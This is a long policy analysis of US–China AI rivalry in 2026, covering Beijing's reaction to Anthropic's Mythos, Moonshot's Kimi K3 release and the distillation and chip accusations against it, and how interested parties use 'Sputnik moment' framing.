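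China's official tone hardened over the summer. In early June Li Yan, of a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, described Anthropic's partners as "an exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed technology it controlled itself. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) also presented the episode as an opportunity for China to promote its own model of AI governance. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reported that by late summer unnamed officials were worried about how the United States might use Mythos against the Chinese economy. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure.

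It is harder to show that Mythos changed what China did. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and state universities building AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack. But Xi Jinping had already called for technological self-reliance in 2025, and Chinese developers were trying to match the best American models anyway. Mythos strengthened the case for security spending, but none of the public statements commits the state to a particular sum or programme.

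### How Beijing might treat a Chinese Mythos

In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* sets out three ways the Chinese government might respond. It could let the company publish the model as usual, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep the model secret for its own use.

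Of the four newsletter writers who estimated the odds, three gave a staged release a 45 to 65% chance, at least as high as either alternative. The fourth, Irene Zhang, gave secrecy 45%, citing China's history of hiding strategic projects such as its nuclear weapons programme. These are informed guesses, and their spread shows how little outsiders can predict.

The case for restriction rests on who inside the Chinese state would gain or lose from an open release. The prestige and customers it would bring China are benefits spread widely, while the security services would have to deal with every dissident and foreign rival having a powerful hacking tool. In July, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. On the other hand, the government had apparently let Moonshot release Kimi K3 that month without close scrutiny, and Xi was praising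 openness in public. Beijing also could not reverse an open-weight release, whereas Washington was able to withdraw a model after three days.

### Secrecy and the cryptography findings

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public but told everyone what it could do. Chinese officials therefore knew enough to be afraid but could not test the model to check whether their fears were justified. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington even though Americans could download and examine it. Openness does not prevent alarm, but it may change what people are alarmed about. After R1, Americans mostly argued about losing their lead, whereas Chinese officials worried that Mythos would help someone attack them.

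Saying nothing might have kept Beijing calm for a time, but silence would have been hard to maintain with more than 50 organisations using the model, and internal documents about it did leak to *Fortune*. A rival that learned of a hidden hacking tool from a leak would probably assume the worst. Sharing more to calm a rival is also risky, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers too.

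Governments and companies faced the same choice over cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and state secrets. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One result was a new attack, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the American standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the US government about separate weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but did not publish them.

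In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

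The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If she is right, a pause in America would not stop others from finding the same weaknesses, and it would delay replacing vulnerable systems. Withholding the details temporarily is easier to defend, since organisations need time to replace their encryption and early publication would help attackers first.

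Foreign governments have another reason to distrust a secret pause. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign communications. The Chinese government, or even the French, cannot tell whether the agency wants time to repair everyone's encryption or to exploit the weaknesses itself, so it would be prudent to start looking for those weaknesses too.

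## Kimi K3 and the second alarm over Chinese models

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back online, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Within a week, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 and using banned chips. But by late November the government had neither punished the company nor stopped American businesses from using Chinese models. This second alarm came faster than the one over DeepSeek's R1 but has so far changed policy less.

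### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and can take in a million tokens at once. According to Taboga, it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A narrower result got more attention. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see).

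In its announcement, quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot itself acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two leaders. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind the best closed models and suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of running the whole index | Tokens per second |
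|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (China) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

R1 had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as its American rival, but K3 was only moderately cheap. K3 needed about 130 million output tokens to complete the index's tests, twice as many as the typical model, so its list price makes it look cheaper than it is. Running the whole index on K3 cost 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest model Taboga compared.

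Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, and an analyst told Morningstar that running the model well takes Nvidia server racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the licence requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. He found seven companies already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, so publishing the weights did not immediately start a price war.

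### Two similar falls in the stock market

The day after K3's launch, Gordon (2026) compared it to DeepSeek's R1 in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. Taboga tested the comparison in October by measuring how far prices fell around each release. He used 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1, because markets had ignored the model for its first few days, and 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3, because they reacted at once.

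| | R1 (% change) | K3 (% change) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1 |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1 |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the largest losses. Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned each time. DeepSeek's low reported costs suggested that AI companies might need far fewer chips than expected, which was bad news for Nvidia. K3 didn't suggest a similar drop in demand for chips. It was another good model at roughly the going price, so it mainly threatened companies that sold similar models and little else.

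Zhipu was the most exposed, because its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they can rely on cloud services, large customer bases and other businesses, and their shares barely moved. Futures contracts linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet publicly listed, fell by 1.8% and 5.0% respectively, though few people trade these contracts and their prices are not very informative.

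Taboga does not treat any of these figures as the effect of a model release. Both periods fell in an earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip stocks in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such events could have deepened the falls or partly offset them, so the releases' effects may have been smaller or larger than the figures. The figures also depend on the dates chosen. The R1 period covers the change over one trading day and the K3 period the change over two.

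Zhipu and MiniMax had no publicly traded shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Still, the July losses suggest investors thought Moonshot's closest Chinese competitors had the most to lose, which fits poorly with the idea that K3 was a Chinese victory over the United States.

### The alarm in Washington

K3 caused alarm within hours of its release, whereas R1 had taken a week. On 17 July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). GlobalData, a research company that tracks social media commentary, found more concern about American leadership than curiosity about what K3 could do, and found that several prominent commentators called it an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026).

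David Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, used the release to argue against regulation. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, referring to bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that he had recommended the same approach for years. It also describes his post as a possible reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be able to block unsafe models.

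The dates do not support Sacks's argument well. The government's interventions delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 by less than three weeks each. Both were on sale when Moonshot announced K3, and both scored higher than it did. Moonshot must have spent far more than three weeks developing a model of K3's size, so the American reviews cannot be the reason it got so close to the American models. Sacks could still be right that the United States would lose its lead if reviews took longer, but K3 is not evidence for that.

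American developers also responded quickly. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 to lead the index. Some commentators speculated that American companies hold back finished models for such occasions, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

### The charges against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable 5 to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of Blackwell-generation chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies (Stan 2026, *White House*).

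Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day. He also raised the possibility of adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department's export control bureau had opened a formal investigation into chip access, but that talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary.

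Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the distillation, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Taboga reports that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using outputs from Anthropic's models to develop K3. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the company has not said which chips it used to train the model either. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who had an obvious interest in the question, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

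China's Ministry of Commerce defended Moonshot on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson called the accusations baseless and an example of "hegemonic behavior". The spokesperson argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to have been made by copying them, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry promised to take "all measures necessary" if the United States harmed Chinese interests.

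The ministry's point about timing is somewhat persuasive. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it must have done most of the work on the base model by then.

Copying from earlier Claude models is more plausible, and the accusation is more detailed. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step tasks. These later became K3's strengths. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and no court has examined its claims.

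### What a copied model proves

A demonstration like Sputnik alarms a government because it seems to show what a rival can do without help. When the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had no satellite in orbit for them to copy. If Moonshot built K3 mostly with its own methods, Chinese developers are close behind American ones and might overtake them. If Moonshot relied heavily on Claude's outputs, K3 shows only that Chinese developers can follow quickly, and they would fall behind if they lost access to American models.

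A government that thinks a rival has better research has reason to spend more on its own research, as the United States did after Sputnik. If it thinks the rival is copying, it has reason to check who opens accounts, punish offenders and protect its companies' models. Kratsios and Bessent took the second view, which let them treat K3 as a threat without conceding that the United States was losing its lead.

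The accusation about chips also affects the argument over export controls. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought K3 showed the limits of the controls. If Moonshot trained it on GB300s in Thailand, the controls failed because a company got around them, not because Chinese engineers had learned to do without the best American chips.

One technical reason to doubt that copying explains everything is that a model trained to imitate another learns what its teacher does, but not how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes. If the imitator has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once in *T* steps is 1 − 0.99^*T*, which is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. A model trained by trial and reward, as R1 was, makes its own mistakes during training and can learn to correct them.

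K3 came second only to Fable 5 in a test of long office projects. Taboga argues that pure imitation should do badly on such work, so Moonshot probably did a good deal of its own training, whatever it took from Claude. American companies also hide most of their models' reasoning, which makes copying harder. But Taboga does not think the test result settles the matter, because a distilled model can still score well on benchmarks.

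For other purposes the origin of K3 hardly matters, because a company that wants a cheaper model or a hacker gets the same service either way. The official security tests were less alarming than the commentary. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability and found it significantly below that of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

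### The defence of open weights

Kratsios had said that the administration supported open-weight models and ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. He objected to large-scale, covert copying. Axios suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

American companies remained worried. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and IBM, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let many researchers look for flaws. They admitted that nobody can recall a released model, but thought that defenders needed models as capable as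 those of attackers. They wanted targeted action against unlawful copying through distillation, but no sweeping restrictions on the technique.

The signatories did not mention K3, Moonshot or China, but many of them would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents them out. Arena, whose tests had put K3 first, also signed. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. He thought it also argued against bans imposed for safety reasons, and found that concern reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. The companies were therefore responding to more than K3.

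On 28 August, after the letter, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models despite the companies' protests.

### What the government had done by December

| Measure | Before K3 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or Entity List for Chinese AI companies | Officials had considered listing several; Zhipu was already listed | Threatened in July, no new action |
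| Ban on Chinese open models | A 2025 bill would have covered federal agencies only | Considered in August, not adopted |
| Security advisory | Kratsios had accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying in April | Issued in September |
| House investigation | Began in April | Report published on 20 November |
| Compulsory disclosure of Chinese models | No public proposal | Under discussion |

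The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the September advisory, which does not bind companies. The government had not fully followed its own warnings. That month, Reuters found that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba, which the FBI had accused of copying Anthropic's technology.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published their joint report on 20 November. Their chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The chairmen expected AI models to be even harder to remove, because developers can download, adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

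The committees recommended building competitive American open models, finding out which Chinese models companies use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit copying and working with allies. Their investigation began three months before K3's release, so K3 cannot have caused it. The report's most worrying security evidence concerns other models. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Zhipu was on the Entity List throughout, so listing evidently does not stop a company from developing or publishing such a model.

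The disclosure rule would be a milder measure. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, the Treasury and Kratsios's office discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Three people told Reuters that officials hoped to discourage companies from using Chinese models without imposing restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and no decision seems to have followed by early December.

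Those two worries help explain why K3 has changed less than R1 did. By July 2026 many American companies depended on cheap open models. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American developers handled 62% of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026 but 23% in the week after K3's release. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so the change in the whole market was probably smaller. A ban would still have hurt American businesses. Relations with China also mattered, since President Xi made a state visit to Washington in September.

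The government also had fewer simple options. After R1, it could require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia was still selling to China. The GB300 was already banned, so the remaining option was to enforce the ban, and investigations take time. The closest thing to a new restriction was the late July 2026 order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies. K3 may have hastened it, but the order concerned a different company and followed many earlier bans on the same products.

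It is too early to conclude that the second alarm did not change policy. Congress took eleven months after R1 to bar DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon, and the House report appeared only four months after K3.

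## Who calls a release a Sputnik moment, and what they ask for

Within a week of Kimi K3's announcement, David Sacks had used it to argue against regulation and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had used it to threaten sanctions. Officials can't work out what to do from benchmark scores alone, so they depend on other people to explain what a result means. In the AI cases, most of those people had a financial or political stake in how the result was interpreted, and many had already been asking for the same policies.

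### Six speakers and their requests

On 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares fell, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". Two days earlier he had called the model "a profound gift to the world". He asked for nothing in the post, but in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, he had written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. In 2024 it funded a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

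The table compares Andreessen with five other speakers. Only Kai-Fu Lee also used the Sputnik comparison, while the rest described a wider race or contest with China. The last row summarises Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, between the announcement of Mythos and the release of K3.

| Speaker | What they said | Stake | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, 2018 | AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment | Runs a venture fund in Beijing | No particular policy |
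| Marc Andreessen, 2023 to 2025 | R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" | Invests in AI start-ups | Less regulation of AI |
| Alexandr Wang, January 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" | Then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor | A five-point plan to win; before that, more military spending on AI |
| Nvidia, January 2025 | America "wins" by sharing its technology | Sells AI chips | Looser chip export controls |
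| OpenAI, March 2025 | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Develops models and needs data centres | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party | Competes with Chinese developers | Tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation, more exports of American AI |

Several of these requests predated the results that seemed to support them. Wang's full-page advertisement ran in *The Washington Post* the day after R1's release, so he must have planned it earlier. Nvidia made its statement a week before R1's release, in an attack on the Biden administration's diffusion rule. As early as 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and sought billions of dollars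 of public money so that OpenAI could compete. An official who heard the claim came to regard it as a sales pitch.

Some of the factual claims were also doubtful. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Careful estimates for 2018 put Chinese public spending on AI research at roughly the American level, though Wang may have meant later years or a broader category of spending.

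Unlike the others, Anthropic cites its own product as the alarming result. It calls Mythos a "wake-up call" and argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for tighter chip controls more than a year earlier, so Mythos was a new argument for an existing request.

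### Opposite requests about chips

People on both sides of the argument over chip exports used R1 as evidence. Amodei responded by asking for a ban on the H20, while Brookings took it as a sign that the controls might be backfiring. By the summer of 2025 Sacks was arguing that China should be able to buy American chips, so that it would have less reason to build its own.

The facts about R1 could not settle the dispute, because the two sides defined winning differently. Many in the Biden administration thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. On that view, every month of delay for China is valuable, and chips are the obvious thing to withhold. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If the aim is market share, it makes little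 sense to refuse to sell chips to a large market.

These beliefs fit the speakers' interests. Chipmakers have openly lobbied for looser chip controls, and War on the Rocks expects many American businesses to ask for further loosening if the AI market falls. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era* suggests that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a commercial reason to emphasise China's strength. If Chinese companies can compete without American chips, the controls only cost Nvidia sales. Anthropic, by contrast, says Chinese companies have world-class engineers but have stayed close only by getting around the controls and copying American models, both of which the government could try to stop.

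Evidence about where Chinese developers get their computing power helps to judge between the two accounts. Anthropic points to a federal case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law does not prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. This evidence suggests that Chinese companies still need American chips.

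One analysis that Anthropic cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, Sacks's fear of losing the Chinese market to Huawei was premature, at least for the most demanding work. The estimate does not disprove his longer-term argument that steady sales would weaken China's motive to develop its own chips. But China started its largest chip programmes years before the controls, so it evidently had other motives.

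### Two studies of industry framing

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017. Lu's companion article in Transformer compares the companies' public statements, testimony and lobbying with their contracts, investments and links to officials. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Palantir and Scale AI used the same rivalry to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, then started a hedge fund that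 invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

This history shows that many speakers profited from the policies they recommended, but it is weaker evidence that they caused those policies. Donations and shared careers give people access to officials, but the officials may have agreed with them already. Axios reported that Biden's senior staff were more preoccupied with China in private than in public, which suggests that they believed what they were told. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the research organisations that shaped Biden's chip policy. The critics of the race narrative therefore have some ties to the network they describe.

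Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a stronger claim in an earlier paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He argued that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and was still one in important respects, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thought the real race to AGI was between companies based mostly in the United States.

The American government tells a similar story to the companies. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) compared how the United States, China and the European Union describe AI. According to a summary by the British International Studies Association, the United States describes itself as a leader under challenge that must win the race, or at least not lose it, and describes Europe as a like-minded partner made difficult by its regulations.

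In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, studies how this story is used against safety rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up oversight to win the race. He does not dispute that AI matters for national security, but he says the claim that deregulation would improve security depends on three assumptions.

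| Assumption | Abiri's answer |
|---|---|
| Moving faster produces a lasting lead | The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months |
| Regulation slows innovation substantially | Clear, well-designed rules reduce uncertainty and can help companies |
| A lead without safeguards makes a country safer | It spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and later brings AI that nobody can control |

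Abiri's answer on lasting leads is persuasive against anyone who would give up permanent safeguards for a few months' advantage. But Anthropic starts from the same narrow gap and concludes that the United States should widen it. It thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a total lead of 12 to 24 months. A gap in test scores is also a poor guide to how long a rival will take to match the next model. The claim about innovation has weaker support, because much of the research on it concerns environmental rules, as he acknowledges. Car makers had years to adapt to emission standards, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

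Abiri and Anthropic agree more about safety. Anthropic warns that close competition would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants a large American lead to relieve that pressure, while Abiri wants governments to keep their safeguards whatever the size of the lead. His theory explains Andreessen's and OpenAI's requests well, but not Anthropic's, because export controls and penalties for distillation are regulations, and their supporters cite the same rivalry to justify them.

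### When interested speakers are right

A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. The company's interest is a reason to look for other evidence, and that evidence is strong for some versions of the claim that there is an AI race.

Chinese developers can compete. K3 ranked third on a widely used index, a result that did not depend on American companies' claims about China, and Moonshot was the second Chinese developer in eighteen months to surprise the market. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If he is right, an American policy aimed at one company, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, would do little to reduce the competition.

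Some Chinese sources also support the American case for controls. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executive had little reason to strengthen Washington's argument, so this is better evidence than a similar statement from Anthropic would be. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military has bought commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. Such purchases can worry the Pentagon even if China's government is not pursuing AGI.

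Much less evidence supports the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI first. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit countries when they are widely used. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of government policy. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing AGI institute, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI will need to interact with the physical world.

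Anthropic has reservations about the word "race" because it can suggest a finish line where one side wins for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest, though elsewhere in the same paper it calls the contest "in large part a race for compute". Its evidence also became outdated quickly. In May it wrote that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open models, but in July Moonshot published K3's weights.

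### The comparison in China

AlphaGo was as useful to Chinese scientists and officials as DeepSeek later was to American companies. The professors who called the Go match a Sputnik moment had advised the government on the 2017 Plan, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the science ministry stood to gain funding or authority if the country's leaders took the match seriously.

Later retellings exaggerate the story. The United States had two new agencies and an education law within a year of Sputnik, while China published its plan sixteen months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Yet Neuron Makers, a website about the history of AI, claims that the American response took years and the Chinese response took months.

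*This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng, 2023) examines who repeats such stories. Meng analysed policy documents and news reports and did fieldwork in Shenzhen, a centre of the technology industry, and Guiyang, the capital of a poorer province that has attracted data centres. She found that international investors and the Chinese state talk about AI in increasingly similar ways. Investors want growing markets and the government wants economic development, so a story about a country rushing to catch up suits both. What happened in practice varied more, depending on state policy, the digital economy and what the main participants did. This helps explain why a venture capitalist such as Lee and a ministry might tell the same story, but fieldwork in two cities cannot show what persuaded the State Council.

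*Qiaoyu Cai on 'The Cultural Politics of Artificial Intelligence in China'* adds that Chinese AI combines commercial motives with symbols and institutions from the Leninist and Maoist past. In *China's AI Strategy*, for example, Di likens the spread of Chinese open-source models among foreign developers and poorer countries to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". In this comparison, too, China is in a contest, but it can win without building the most powerful model.

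By 2026 Chinese state media were rejecting the Sputnik label. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) blames it on Western analysts "still confined by Cold War mentality", and lists Chinese breakthroughs from quantum communications to hypersonic systems. Two weeks earlier, Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) had explained that "DeepSeek moment" borrowed the logic of Sputnik, and asked whether Americans would keep building walls or learn. An American opinion piece, *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), called a Chinese AI model today's equivalent of the satellite. All three articles appeared before K3.

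The change in China is understandable. In 2017 its scientists could use a foreign triumph to ask their government for money. In 2026 the triumphs were Chinese, and American alarm could lead to more chip controls. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile in order to influence American policy. That is plausible, though Nvidia has similar reasons to play down what controls can achieve.

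### Does the framing change minds?

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine argues that stories like the Sputnik one are central drivers of AI law because they determine what policymakers think needs regulating. Case studies can show that officials use a story, but an experiment can better test whether hearing it changes anyone's opinion.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019 as part of GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They assigned people at random to four groups. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and three groups then read a further message. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the wording:

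- The nationalist message argued for much more government investment. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.
- The war-risk message warned of accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought people could still create AI for the good of the world.

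People then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The averages below are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and exclude "I don't know" answers.

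| Further message | People | Agreed with military investment | Average score for military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Support was slightly lower among those who read it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the average score fell by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the share who agreed fell by about three percentage points. GovAI's *Executive summary* describes the decrease as slight.

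The experiment shows that adding a nationalist argument to an arms-race framing made little difference. It did not test the effect of the race framing itself, because all four groups had read about an arms race before giving their opinions. Many Americans may also have believed the message already. In another part of the survey, 53% rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for American research. A short text about a memo is also a much weaker stimulus than weeks of news about a rival's product.

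More recent polls didn't randomly give people different arguments, so they can't measure the effect of framing, but they do show that answers depend heavily on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025, a few months after R1. 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at least that high. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry reflects general attitudes to China, in which case a new Chinese model may change it very little.

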